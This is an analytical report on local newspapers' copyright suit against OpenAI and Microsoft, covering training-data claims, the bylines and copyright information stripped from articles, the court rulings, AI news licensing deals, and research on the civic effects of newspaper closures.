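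The publishers allege that they have no examples of their own because OpenAI has since withdrawn the versions of ChatGPT that produced those answers. They believe the old versions would have reproduced their articles too. Elsewhere they write only that the models have "likely reproduced" their work, and they add that OpenAI alone has the records of its products' responses to users.

This is a reasonable argument for letting them see the records, but it doesn't establish that copying happened in their case. Language models are more likely to memorize a passage that appears many times in their training data. A prominent *Times* investigation may be reproduced or quoted at length on many websites, while a story about high school seniors in Valley Stream may appear on only one. So the original local reporting these papers are proudest of is probably among the text a model is least likely to repeat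 word for word.

The withdrawal of models also doesn't explain well why the publishers lack examples from search. ChatGPT still looks up web pages when it answers questions, so they could have asked it about their own recent stories and attached the results. Perhaps they did and found only paraphrases and links, or perhaps their lawyers didn't think examples were necessary yet. The publishers do allege that search answers use their articles "oftentimes verbatim or in close paraphrase", but they again rely on other publishers' tests.

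The lack of examples weakens the claims about training less, because copying an article into a dataset could infringe its copyright even if no user saw any of it.

### Whether their journalism was "essential"

The publishers write that their journalism was "essential to the Defendants' explosive growth". For any one paper, this is very hard to believe. Removing the *McCook Gazette* from C4 would remove one token in 230,000, and users of a model trained on the rest would almost certainly not notice. Removing all 35 plaintiffs' papers would remove less than 0.1 percent of the tokens. Edited news is probably worth more to a developer than the average web page, so the papers' share of the value is probably somewhat larger than their share of the tokens, but it would have to be enormously larger for them to be essential.

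Although a developer could do without any one of the thousands of local papers in the United States, a model trained on none of them would presumably know much less about small towns, county courts and school districts. Nobody seems to have measured the difference, and the publishers cite no experiment that compares a model trained on local news with one trained without it. OpenAI's stated aim for WebText, to build "as large and diverse a dataset as possible", suggests that the company wanted many sources and did not much care about any particular one.

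A single paper can matter far more when ChatGPT searches the web. If a user asks how a school board voted last night and only a *Valley News* reporter attended, ChatGPT may have no other source. But the paper would be essential only to that one answer, and the publishers claim much more than that. The user would also usually need just a fact, and copyright doesn't protect facts.

Near the end of their factual allegations, the publishers make the more defensible claim that the defendants could not have succeeded without "copyrighted material such as the Publishers' works". OpenAI has largely conceded this about copyrighted material in general.

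### The House of Lords quotation

Early in the complaint, the publishers write that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded "in testimony before the British House of Lords" that it is "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials".

The quotation is genuine, but it comes from OpenAI's *Written evidence (LLM0113)*, dated 5 December 2023, which the company submitted to a House of Lords committee's inquiry into large language models. Altman's name does not appear in the document. The publishers cite it in a later footnote to the complaint, where they correctly attribute the sentence to OpenAI.

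There is no sign that Altman also said it to the committee in person. The oral sessions shown on UK Parliament's *Large language models* page took place on 21 and 28 November 2023, before OpenAI sent its evidence. The witnesses came from Google DeepMind, the German AI company Aleph Alpha and the British government. The page shows only the latest sessions, so Altman could have appeared earlier, but the publishers don't cite an earlier appearance.

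The mistake is minor, since OpenAI is the defendant and made the statement itself. It is more questionable for the publishers to present the statement as proof that the copying was willful, meaning that OpenAI knew it was breaking the law or didn't care. OpenAI was arguing that developers cannot avoid copyrighted material because copyright covers "virtually every sort of human expression", including blog posts and forum posts. It wrote that training a model only on century-old books and drawings "might yield an interesting experiment" but would not meet people's needs. In the next paragraph, it said it believed that copyright law does not forbid training.

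OpenAI admitted to using copyrighted works but denied that this was illegal. The admission helps the publishers because OpenAI can't easily suggest now that it used little protected material. But it doesn't help them show that OpenAI needed news, let alone local news.

The same document also bears on the paywall allegation. OpenAI told the committee that its training data came from the public internet, licensed sources, and users and human trainers. It said it was negotiating with rights holders for access to material that was "otherwise inaccessible". This suggests that OpenAI thought it had to ask for access to restricted content, though a company's account of its own conduct is not strong evidence of what its crawlers collected.

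### What OpenAI knew about the missing bylines

Thirty of the publishers currently rely entirely on the CMI claim. They must prove that OpenAI removed the CMI intentionally and had reason to know that doing so would help or hide infringement.

The publishers' best evidence that OpenAI intended to remove copyright management information (CMI) is its own account of how it used the programs Dragnet and Newspaper. The makers of both programs had published descriptions of what the programs did, so OpenAI could have known that they would remove bylines and copyright notices along with menus and advertisements. The publishers add that other plaintiffs have found full articles in WebText without their CMI.

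Their evidence from C4 is weaker. Richner Communications and the other publishers attached examples from the *Long Island Herald* and the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette*, and say the C4 versions lack the headline, byline, date and copyright notice. They argue that it "follows from these examples" that OpenAI removed the information, but the examples don't show this, because Google's researchers made C4. Their published cleaning rules kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a period, which would have deleted most headlines and bylines whatever OpenAI did with its own copy.

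It is harder still to prove that OpenAI had reason to know the removal would help or hide infringement. An obvious innocent explanation for using extraction software is that clean text is better for training. The publishers reply that the removal also benefited OpenAI in other ways. They argue that a model trained on articles with their copyright notices might repeat the notices, which would make users hesitate to reuse the text and alert publishers to the copying. They also note that OpenAI promises to cover some business customers' costs if ChatGPT's output infringes copyright, which they say shows that it expected infringement.

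That promise suggests that OpenAI saw a risk of infringing output, but it has no obvious connection to bylines. The dates also weaken the publishers' argument. OpenAI chose the two programs for GPT-2, years before it released ChatGPT, and publicly named them, which would be odd if its purpose was concealment. The argument would be stronger for later models, when OpenAI had paying users and news organizations had begun to sue, but the publishers are only guessing that OpenAI used the same software for those models.

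Judges have nevertheless let some similar claims proceed. In April 2025 the Southern District of New York ruled that the *Daily News*, its sister papers and the Center for Investigative Reporting had stated valid claims against OpenAI for removing CMI, but that the *Times* had not. None of them had a valid removal claim against Microsoft. The court also rejected their claims that the defendants had distributed copies without CMI. The Richner suit seems to reflect this ruling, since its CMI claim is only for removal and only against OpenAI. That December, Stein allowed another claim of intentional removal to proceed in the Ziff Davis case, as Sookman describes.

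### Whether a missing byline hurts anyone

The publishers must also show a concrete injury to have standing. Manhattan judges split on this point in two suits that news sites filed against OpenAI in February 2024.

Raw Story and AlterNet sued together and brought only claims over copyright management information (CMI). They could not see the training data and relied on public "approximations" of it, according to Patently-O's *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024). They also argued that if ChatGPT had been trained on articles with their bylines, it would have included the bylines in its answers. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case in November 2024. She found that the companies lacked standing to seek damages or an injunction and refused to let them rewrite the complaint, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024).

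The Intercept fared better before Judge Jed Rakoff. He reasoned that the DMCA protects CMI to give authors the same incentives as ordinary copyright, so a violation causes the same kind of harm courts have long recognized in copyright cases. Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) notes that McMahon had concluded the opposite.

Raw Story then asked the court to reconsider, arguing that every other group of plaintiffs in the consolidated OpenAI litigation had survived a challenge to its standing to sue over CMI removal. The court refused in 2025, holding that an inconsistency between two rulings was not the "extraordinary circumstance" needed to reopen a final order, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re: OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025).

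Raw Story appealed to the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind the Manhattan trial court. At the March 2026 hearing, Judges Richard Wesley and Dennis Jacobs questioned OpenAI's lawyer skeptically (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI faces skeptical Second Circuit panel in Raw Story Media appeal*, 2026). On 4 December the appeals court revived the case and told the trial court to let Raw Story amend its complaint. According to Raw Story (2026), the judges agreed that text extraction, the alleged method of removing copyright management information, involved copying the articles without permission, a traditional form of copyright injury.

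The court voted two to one (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*). Wesley wrote for the majority. Jacobs dissented despite his questions in March, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same alleged harm if the copyright management information (CMI) had been left in place. His objection has some force, since an unauthorized copy of a *Herald* story is still unauthorized if it carries the reporter's name. The majority left open whether removing CMI is an injury in itself.

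The decision greatly helps the thirty publishers in the Richner suit that have no infringement claim. They accuse OpenAI of the same kind of text extraction, so they should now be able to establish standing at this stage without proving that a missing byline harmed them. They also don't appear to need registered works to do so, because registration doesn't affect whether an owner was injured. The decision helps less with their allegations about ChatGPT's answers, because the majority's reasoning, as reported, concerns the copying involved in extraction.

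The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, has been considering a different limit on CMI claims. Under the "identicality rule", a plaintiff has a claim only if the copy without CMI is otherwise identical to the original. The court scheduled argument on the rule in *Doe 1 v. GitHub* for February 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *2d Ciruit oral argument in Raw Story Media v. OpenAI* (2026). Its ruling would not bind a Manhattan judge. If a judge there adopted the rule anyway, the publishers could probably still sue over training copies that preserve the full body of an article, but not over chatbot answers that paraphrase it.

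## Why AI companies' payments passed small papers by

Matthew Platkin, the lawyer for the newspapers in the Richner suit, told Dudley that they are "a group of companies that are not at the table on these issues". Since 2023, AI companies have agreed to pay dozens of publishers for their journalism, but no publicly reported deal names any of his clients. His description fits independent owners well, but local newspapers in general less well, because more than 200 local titles have deals through the large chain that owns them.

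Dudley doesn't report whether any of the plaintiffs asked OpenAI or Microsoft for a license before suing. CNN tried to reach terms with Perplexity, an AI search company, before suing it in May 2026. The eight Alden dailies that sued in 2024 had not been in active talks with OpenAI or Microsoft, according to an Axios story reposted by WWSG, a speakers' agency. The small papers may likewise have received no offer.

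### The publishers that AI companies pay

The Associated Press signed the first major news deal with OpenAI in July 2023. The table below lists the largest and best-known deals since then, based on Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026) and Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026).

| Publisher | AI company | Date | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | OpenAI | July 2023 | Not disclosed; two years |
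| Axel Springer | OpenAI | December 2023 | About $13 million a year for three years |
| Financial Times | OpenAI | April 2024 | $5 million to $10 million a year |
| News Corp | OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
| The New York Times | Amazon | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| CNN, Fox News, USA Today and others | Meta | December 2025 | Not disclosed |
| News Corp | Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
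| Reach (UK) | Amazon | March 2026 | Depends on use |
| Publisher of *The Times of India* | OpenAI | September 2026 | About $5 million a year |
| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | September 2026 | About $3 million a year |

These sums are rough because Everything-PR, a public relations trade site, collects them from other outlets and found a dollar amount for only about one deal in five. The Associated Press's fee is secret, but Axios' *Major U.S. newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for copyright infringement* (2024) put its fee and those of Axel Springer and the *Financial Times* at "millions of dollars annually". In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organizations between $1 million and $5 million a year, so News Corp got far more than most. The Indian deals suggest that the usual range hasn't changed much.

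What the companies buy has changed more. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, finds that training is becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Buyers increasingly want current articles that a chatbot can look up and cite. *Le Monde*'s deal with Perplexity, for example, excludes training altogether. But the *Times* licensed its articles to Amazon for training, and PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* reported in June 2026 that publishers who refused Google training rights could lose their fees.

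This trend doesn't favor the Richner plaintiffs. Much of their case concerns old articles that OpenAI allegedly copied for training, and AI companies seem less and less interested in paying for those.

### Local papers that do have deals

USA Today Co., called Gannett until late 2025, is the clearest exception to Platkin's claim. In July 2025 it licensed *USA Today* and more than 200 local papers to Perplexity for a share of advertising revenue. Its local papers were also part of the Meta deal that December. Lee Enterprises, another large owner of local papers, joined Perplexity's revenue-sharing program in 2024.

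Apple announced on 30 November 2026 that it would pay publishers whose reporting appears in answers from its assistant Siri AI. The first group includes several of USA Today Co.'s local papers, such as *The Arizona Republic* and *The Tennessean*. Apple will reportedly pay according to use (Scire, 2026, *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*). When Scire asked Siri for news around Boston, it linked to the homepages of *The Boston Globe* and two local television stations, none of which is on Apple's list. One test doesn't establish much, but an assistant can evidently answer a local question and send the user to outlets that have no deal.

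Google's program may reach smaller papers. It began as a pilot in December 2025 and had more than 400 publications worldwide by October 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program* (2026). Google pays them for the right to develop AI features with their content but hasn't disclosed how much. Writing for a Japanese trade site, 久遠 (2026) reported in *グーグルのNews AIパイロット、提携パブリッシャーが400社超に拡大 地域メディアもライセンス対象へ* that the new members included local outlets. It is unclear how many of them are small or independent, and a single chain can account for many publications.

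OpenAI also reached a deal in September 2026 with Village Media, a Canadian company that runs local news sites. Village Media gets funding, technical support and credits for OpenAI's software, and ChatGPT can cite its articles. Neither company seems to have published the cash amount.

Some small papers may have deals that nobody has reported. Amazon says it has more than 200 agreements with publishers, whereas the Tow Center, a journalism research institute at Columbia University, had found 13, according to Digiday's *Publishers rate Big Tech’s AI licensing deals*. Still, the known cases suggest that an owner's size matters much more than whether its papers are local. *The Tennessean*, for example, is covered by AI deals because its owner, USA Today Co., made them. Even a large owner doesn't get paid by every AI company, though. USA Today Co. sued OpenAI in October 2026 for $250 million over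 articles from 19 of its publications.

### Grants for using AI

OpenAI and Microsoft have given money to local journalism, mostly to help newsrooms use AI. In 2023 OpenAI gave $5 million in cash and $5 million in software credits to the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local news. It committed another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits, in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). The first round led to grants for 31 newsrooms. If all the cash had gone to them, the average grant would have been about $160,000. Most of the Richner plaintiffs are commercial companies, so they presumably could not have applied.

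The two companies also fund a program run by the Lenfest Institute, the nonprofit that owns *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. Each promised $2.5 million in cash and the same amount in credits, according to Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program for big-city dailies* (2024). The first five newsrooms each got $500,000 to employ an AI specialist for two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). The institute later added five more newsrooms.

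Two of the first five grant recipients, *The Seattle Times* and *Newsday*, sued both funders in September 2026. Microsoft said it was surprised by the lawsuit, PYMNTS reported. Taking the grant and then suing is consistent, because the money paid for staff and software and the papers are suing over their articles.

Axios says OpenAI has "invested heavily" in licensing agreements with local news organizations, but most of its examples are grants. The main exception is Axios's own deal, which it discloses. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to help Axios open newsrooms in four cities, including Boulder, Colorado, in return for access to part of Axios's archive. Boulder's existing daily, the *Daily Camera*, sued OpenAI later that year. OpenAI's support for local news can therefore fund a local publisher's competitor.

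Tom Rubin, OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content, told Axios that OpenAI makes such deals to serve its mission, not out of commercial need. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios wants to save local news with AI*, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei discussed his own deal in more businesslike terms: "If that payment feels like it's a fair transaction price, you say yes."

OpenAI's cash grants to the American Journalism Project and Lenfest are small by the standards of licensing. They total $12.5 million over several years, about what News Corp's reported deal is worth every three months. A newsroom also can't count on a grant as it could on a contract, since OpenAI doesn't owe it another one.

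### Why a small archive fetches little

A contract takes lawyers' time whether it covers *The Wall Street Journal* or the *McCook Gazette*, a Nebraska paper with 23 employees. Dudley counts roughly 5,400 papers that produce most of the country's local journalism. If each contract cost $10,000 to negotiate, which is only a guess, an AI company would spend $54 million on separate deals with all of them before it paid for any articles. Most publishers can afford neither formal deals nor lawsuits, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025).

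AI companies have therefore tended to start with the biggest sellers. In the United States, OpenAI has signed with the Associated Press, News Corp, Hearst, *The Washington Post* and others, all of them large or nationally known. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spent more than a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. The US deals show that he is clearly wrong about the number, but the preference for large publishers seems real.

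The bigger problem is that a buyer will pay at most what it would lose by going without. A developer would lose almost nothing by leaving out the *Gazette* or any other single paper, though it might lose a good deal by leaving out all of them. The best economic argument for bargaining together is that if every paper bargains alone, their payments could add up to far less than their work is worth as a whole.

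A paper has more bargaining power when a chatbot's answer depends on last night's news and no other outlet has it. But few people ask a chatbot about any one town, and anyone may repeat the facts a paper reports. Perplexity's whole reply to CNN's lawsuit was "You can't copyright facts."

The papers also have less bargaining power because developers have already copied their articles. A publisher normally gets its price by withholding its articles until the buyer pays, but a developer that already has ten years of the *Valley News* doesn't need to buy them. The publisher can still sell access to new articles, or a promise not to sue over the old ones. That promise is worth only as much as the lawsuit it prevents, so the thirty Richner publishers without an infringement claim can charge less for it.

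Karen Rønde, who leads Danish publishers' joint negotiating body, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google, which makes Gemini, do not dispute having trained on Danish articles, "but they will not pay for it".

Publishers can at least try to keep their future articles from AI companies. In May 2026 Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, began telling bots to stay away unless it had approved them, partly to make AI companies negotiate. This is only a request, and some bots ignore it. TollBit, a company that helps websites charge AI bots, says on its page *Monetize AI companies that scrape your website for free* that it detected more than 22 billion AI scrapes in the first half of 2026. About 1.9 billion of them, it says, bypassed or ignored such instructions. A small paper also has less to gain from blocking, because AI companies are much less likely to notice that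 its articles are missing.

### A hypothetical licensing pool

Suppose AI companies paid $42.5 million a year into a pool for all 5,400 newspapers. The $42.5 million figure comes from a fund that Perplexity set up in October 2025 to pay publishers whose work its Comet browser uses. The rest of this example is invented or estimated.

The simplest way to divide the pool is by word count, using tokens in C4, the public dataset that the publishers' consultant searched, as a proxy for words. The Richner plaintiffs have about 129 million tokens across nearly 400 titles, or roughly 320,000 per title. At that rate, 5,400 papers would have about 1.7 billion tokens. If we round the total up to 2 billion to leave some room for the big dailies, the payment would be a little over two cents per token.

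The alternative is to guarantee every title $5,000 and divide the rest by word count. The guarantees would cost $27 million, leaving $15.5 million, or about three-quarters of a cent per token.

| Owner | Titles | Tokens | By word count only | With $5,000 per title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rye Media Partners | 1 | 118,855 | $2,500 | $5,900 |
| Rust Publishing NE (*McCook Gazette*) | 1 | 677,230 | $14,400 | $10,200 |
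| Newspapers of New Hampshire | 3 | 2,346,200 | $49,900 | $33,200 |
| CherryRoad Media | About 102 | 15,854,582 | $336,900 | $632,900 |
| Imaginary national daily | 1 | 100,000,000 | $2,125,000 | $780,000 |

Neither method would pay *The Rye Record* or the *Gazette* enough to fund a full-time reporter. The guarantee would more than double the *Record*'s payment but reduce the *Gazette*'s, because the *Gazette* has more text than the average title. The *Valley News* and its two sister papers would also receive less.

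A minimum fee per paper, meant to protect small papers, would give the largest dollar increase to CherryRoad, a chain that owns many very small papers. A minimum per owner would avoid that, but someone would have to decide which papers have the same owner. Five of the Richner plaintiffs, for example, are based in the same Missouri city and probably share an owner.

The results depend heavily on the size of the pool. If the pool were ten times larger and divided by word count, the *Gazette* would get $144,000, enough for perhaps two or three reporters. Many of the newer deals pay by use instead, which would help a paper that is often the only source on its town but could leave other papers with almost nothing.

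### Collective licenses and crawler fees

Small publishers can already join several collective licensing schemes, most of which are cheap or free to enter, but these schemes have too few buyers.

Really Simple Licensing, launched in September 2025, is a standard that lets a website state its terms in a file that bots can read. A publisher can permit some uses and charge for others, whereas the older robots.txt file mostly just states whether bots may access the site. The publisher can also join the RSL Collective, which plans to sell AI companies one license covering all its members' work. When co-founder Doug Leeds spoke to the Reuters Institute in 2026, the Collective had about 1,500 media members, but its license wasn't yet active. In September 2026 the blog post *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI. It's complicated* noted that no major AI vendor had agreed to comply with the standard.

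Trade groups have found some AI companies willing to pay, though not the largest ones. The News/Media Alliance offers its members, about 2,200 publications, two ready-made contracts. One is with ProRata, a startup that puts AI search boxes on publishers' websites. ProRata estimates how much each publisher's articles contributed to an answer and shares half of the advertising revenue accordingly. The other is with Bria, which sells AI tools to businesses and also gives publishers half of the revenue. Neither company seems to have published what a typical member earns.

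Microsoft, one of the defendants in the Richner suit, runs its own marketplace. Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) presents it as a way for publishers to sell licensed content to AI developers. Its first partners were large, including the Associated Press, People Inc. and USA Today Co. Digiday's *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its ‘click-to-sign’ publisher AI content marketplace* reports that publishers accept standard "click-to-sign" terms. These should make it much cheaper to sign up small papers later. Microsoft was still testing what to pay publishers.

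Snowflake's marketplace, which sells news to businesses for use in AI agents, is the only one with a reported price. In June 2026, Snowflake signed 17 publishers to deals that Everything-PR describes as "six-figure." The named publishers are again large.

A paper can also charge the bots that crawl its website. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, began testing this in July 2025. According to its *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025), the site's owner sets a price and chooses which crawlers must pay it. A crawler's operator can agree to the price through the crawler's ordinary exchange with the website, and a card processor handles the payments.

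The income from charging AI crawlers per page is likely to be tiny. Leaky Paywall's *Cloudflare's Pay-Per-Crawl* estimates that AI crawlers account for 1 to 2 percent of page views, so a site with a million views a month might earn $20 a month at a tenth of a cent per page, or $200 at a full cent. Leaky Paywall sells subscription software and has an interest in making pay-per-crawl look bad. But TollBit, which has the opposite interest, reports figures that imply a similar share, about 2 percent of the visits it analyzed.

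The *Valley News* gets 600,000 page views a month. By the same arithmetic, it would earn $60 to $120 a month at a cent per page. The higher figure is about what it gets from selling 60 weekday copies. It could charge more, but the companies running the crawlers could then refuse to pay and use other sites instead.

Cloudflare now calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because an AI product might cite a page in thousands of answers after a bot fetches it once. Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter* describes experiments with payment per use. Cloudflare's partners so far include Ceramic.ai and You.com, which are far smaller than OpenAI.

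Larger publishers are organizing too. *The New York Times* has joined SPUR, a coalition that the BBC, the *Financial Times*, *The Guardian* and other British publishers founded to agree on common standards for AI licensing (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). SPUR does not negotiate for its members, so a small paper that joined would still have to find a buyer itself.

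Denmark has gone furthest with collective bargaining. Almost its entire news industry negotiates through one organization, so OpenAI can't sign the biggest publisher and ignore the rest. OpenAI hasn't signed with any of them, and in February 2026 the organization announced that it was suing. Bargaining together may be necessary for small publishers, but the Danish case suggests it isn't enough if the buyer thinks it can lawfully use the articles for free.

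### Laws on paying for news

American newspapers can't simply copy the Danes, because competitors that set a price together risk breaking antitrust law. The federal Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have removed that risk for a limited time by letting publishers with fewer than 1,500 full-time employees bargain as a group with the largest online platforms. All the Richner plaintiffs would probably have qualified, since even Ogden has only about 1,400 employees. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved versions in 2022 and 2023, but the bill never became law. Its sponsors were mainly concerned with Google and Facebook, and it might not have covered OpenAI, which was much smaller then.

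In 2023, California Assemblymember Buffy Wicks introduced AB 886, which would require large platforms to pay a "journalism usage fee" when they used local news and sold advertising beside it (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, *Assemblymember Wicks authors bill to make Big Tech pay usage fees*, 2023). The state Assembly passed it 46 to 6, although Meta had threatened to remove news from its platforms (Butler Eagle, *Calif. bill to make Big Tech pay publishers for news advances*).

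A critical commentary in CalMatters (2024) described the bill as a charge for links that would apply only to Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. By that account, Microsoft would have owed money for links in its search engine, but OpenAI would have owed nothing. The bill might have covered AI answers that quoted news next to advertisements, but it wasn't designed to charge for training.

Lawmakers dropped AB 886 in August 2024 in favor of an agreement with Google. The deal promised $175 million for local journalism over five years and funded an AI program, according to The Markup's *California tried to make Google pay news outlets* (2024). The Markup put Google's contribution at $172 million, while LAist, which ran the same report, put it at $122.5 million. Google agreed to a fixed sum instead of a fee that would have grown with its use of the articles.

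California's newest law, the Community NEWS Act, uses tax credits to support news organizations instead of charging for news. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. News organizations get $20,000 a year for each of their first five full-time journalists and $15,000 for each additional one, with more for new hires. An organization that owes less tax than its credit gets the difference in cash. A newsroom with eight journalists would get $145,000 a year, far more than any one small paper would get from the hypothetical pool. *California’s Community NEWS Act (AB 2222)* (2026), by Rebuild Local News, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, projects more than $200 million in support over five years, with the first money likely to arrive in 2028.

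None of these measures makes AI companies pay for the articles they use. The Community NEWS Act raises its money by ending a state tax deduction for executive pay above $1 million, which may increase taxes for corporations in any industry, including AI companies.

Illinois and New York already have similar credits, and New Mexico's begins in 2027. Richner Communications, *The Rye Record* and *The New Mexican* are in these states, so they may be able to claim a credit. Rebuild Local News mentions no such program in New Hampshire or Vermont, where the *Valley News* is read.

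## The Free Press Initiative's case for the lawsuit

The fullest argument for the Richner suit from outside the coalition is a column that Brier Dudley of *The Seattle Times* wrote for a free weekly newsletter. The *Bothell Reporter*, in the Seattle suburbs, reprinted it on 10 July 2026. The headline called the suit "a righteous battle" and credited "The Free Press Institute", though the project's name is the Free Press Initiative. Dudley openly advocates for the suit and compares AI platforms to a pawnshop full of stolen goods.

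*The Seattle Times*, Dudley's employer, sued the same defendants in September, so it now stands to gain from the position he defended. The main source of figures on the decline of newspapers is an annual survey by Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Dudley contributed to the 2025 edition and wrote an article to accompany the 2026 one. Microsoft also helped pay for the 2025 edition, so both sides have ties to the survey and neither can easily dismiss its counts.

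Dudley's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Independent local papers sustain civic life.
2. Their decline has left Americans less informed about civic matters and more polarized, and further losses would make this worse.
3. The papers can't survive in the long run unless the businesses that use their work online pay for it.
4. Technology companies and their allies have defeated the laws that would have required payment, so the courts are the best hope left.
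5. A win or a good settlement could help roughly 5,400 papers get paid, not only the plaintiffs.

Dudley says a win wouldn't save the industry by itself. He also anticipates the objection that anyone may repeat a fact, and argues that local reporters research, conceive and present their stories, and that the result deserves protection. The US Supreme Court held in 1991 that copyright covers the presentation but not the research, however much work the research took.

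### What a town loses when its paper closes

Economists and political scientists have studied the first two claims for years. The main difficulty is that newspapers don't close at random. A county that is losing jobs and residents is more likely to lose its paper, and its voter turnout and public finances might have worsened even if the paper had survived.

The broadest study of turnout is *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (2011), by Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson. They looked at US counties where daily papers opened or closed between 1869 and 2004, and used the timing to separate the papers' effect from existing trends. One additional daily raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points. Most of the effect came from a county's first paper, which raised turnout by about one point, or 200 votes in a county with 20,000 eligible voters. After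 radio and television arrived, the effect on turnout shrank in presidential elections but not in congressional ones. The economists found no clear evidence that newspapers helped or hurt incumbents.

A more recent test is the closure of *The Cincinnati Post* at the end of 2007. The date had been fixed 30 years in advance, so a sudden local slump can't explain the timing. Sam Schulhofer-Wohl and Miguel Garrido found in *Do Newspapers Matter?* (2013) that in the Kentucky suburbs that had relied on the *Post* most, fewer people ran for local office after it closed, incumbents became more likely to win, and turnout fell. Turnout was still lower nearly three years later, although the other effects faded. The *Post* had a circulation of only 27,000 when it closed, similar to that of some of the Richner publishers. But the economists acknowledge that their estimates are imprecise, and the estimates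 come from a single closure.

Public borrowing gives a clearer measure of the cost. In *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy compared municipal bonds in counties that had lost a newspaper with bonds in similar counties that had not. Borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after a closure. On a $10 million bond, that is $5,000 to $11,000 a year. Local governments also paid higher wages and ran larger deficits. The likely explanation is that officials spend less carefully when no reporter is watching, and lenders charge for the added risk. The researchers also used the spread of Craigslist to check that economic decline wasn't the cause. Craigslist took classified advertising from newspapers, and its spread had little to do with how well local governments managed their money.

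Corruption is harder to measure because researchers can count only the cases that prosecutors bring. Ted Matherly and Brad Greenwood found in *No News Is Bad News* (2024) that federal corruption charges rose by about 7 percent after a major daily closed. New online outlets didn't seem to make up for the loss. More charges could reflect more energetic prosecutors rather than more corruption. But prosecutors presumably get fewer leads once a paper closes, so corruption could have risen more than the charges did.

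The evidence on polarization is weaker. *Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior* (2018), by Joshua Darr, Matthew Hitt and Johanna Dunaway, matched counties that had lost a paper with similar counties that had not. Split-ticket voting, in which people back one party for president and another for the Senate, was about 1.9 percent lower after a closure. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers have measured, and counties that lose a paper may differ in other ways.

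The same three researchers later studied *The Desert Sun* in Palm Springs, California, which dropped national politics from its opinion page for a month in 2019. In *Home Style Opinion* (2021), they found that politically engaged people there felt less distant from the other party than similar people in a comparable city. This study was closer to an experiment, but it examined the effect of changing a paper's content, not of losing the paper altogether.

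Most of this research is about closures, though many papers shrink for years without closing. For *The Decline of Local News and Its Effects* (2018), Danny Hayes and Jennifer Lawless surveyed the same people in 2010 and 2014. Where local coverage of elections to the House of Representatives declined, people's political knowledge and participation fell. This finding is relevant to a paper like the *Valley News*, which has cut jobs and a print day but still covers its towns.

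The research supports Dudley's claim that local papers sustain civic life, and it supports a modest version of his claim about harm. The measured effects are mostly small, and much too small to show that the loss of newspapers caused the polarization of American politics, which has many other plausible causes. Several of the studies cover only daily papers, but most newspapers that have disappeared recently were weeklies. A weekly may be the only outlet in its town, so its closure could do more damage than the loss of a second daily in a city, but there is much less evidence about weeklies.

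### Two decades of closures

The reasons newspapers have been closing help show whether they need AI companies' money to survive. *The State of Local News 2025* (Metzger, 2025) counted 8,891 US newspapers in 2005 and 5,419 twenty years later. Over that period, the industry lost more than three-quarters of its jobs, and print circulation fell by about 70 percent. Metzger attributes the collapse mainly to the failure of print advertising, which had paid for American newspapers for a century.

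OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after most of these losses had happened. Medill tracked 130 closures in its 2024 report and 136 in its 2025 report, according to Poynter (2025). Even if AI had caused all 266 closures, it would explain less than a tenth of the total.

Dudley's Medill article *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (Local News Initiative, 2026) reports that the number of counties with no locally based news source rose from 212 to 238. The increase is the largest in at least five years, and most of the counties are in the Midwest. Nearly three papers closed each week. *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (Local News Initiative, 2026) adds that newspaper employment and readership continued to fall.

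The number of counties without news is clearly rising faster, since the 2025 report had added only six. The closure rate is less unusual. The net loss of 3,472 papers between 2005 and 2025 averages more than three a week, a little above the 2026 rate. But because fewer papers remain, three closures a week would remove about 2.9 percent of them in a year, compared with an average decline of about 2.4 percent a year since 2005. The comparison is rough because the older figure includes mergers and subtracts new papers.

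The number of counties without a local news source can jump even if closures rise only slightly, because 1,525 counties had only one source left in 2025, usually a weekly. One owner's decision can therefore have a large effect. Paddock Publications closed more than a dozen papers in June 2026, including the one in Anna, Illinois. Local News Initiative reports that closures that year left a 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois with essentially no local journalism.

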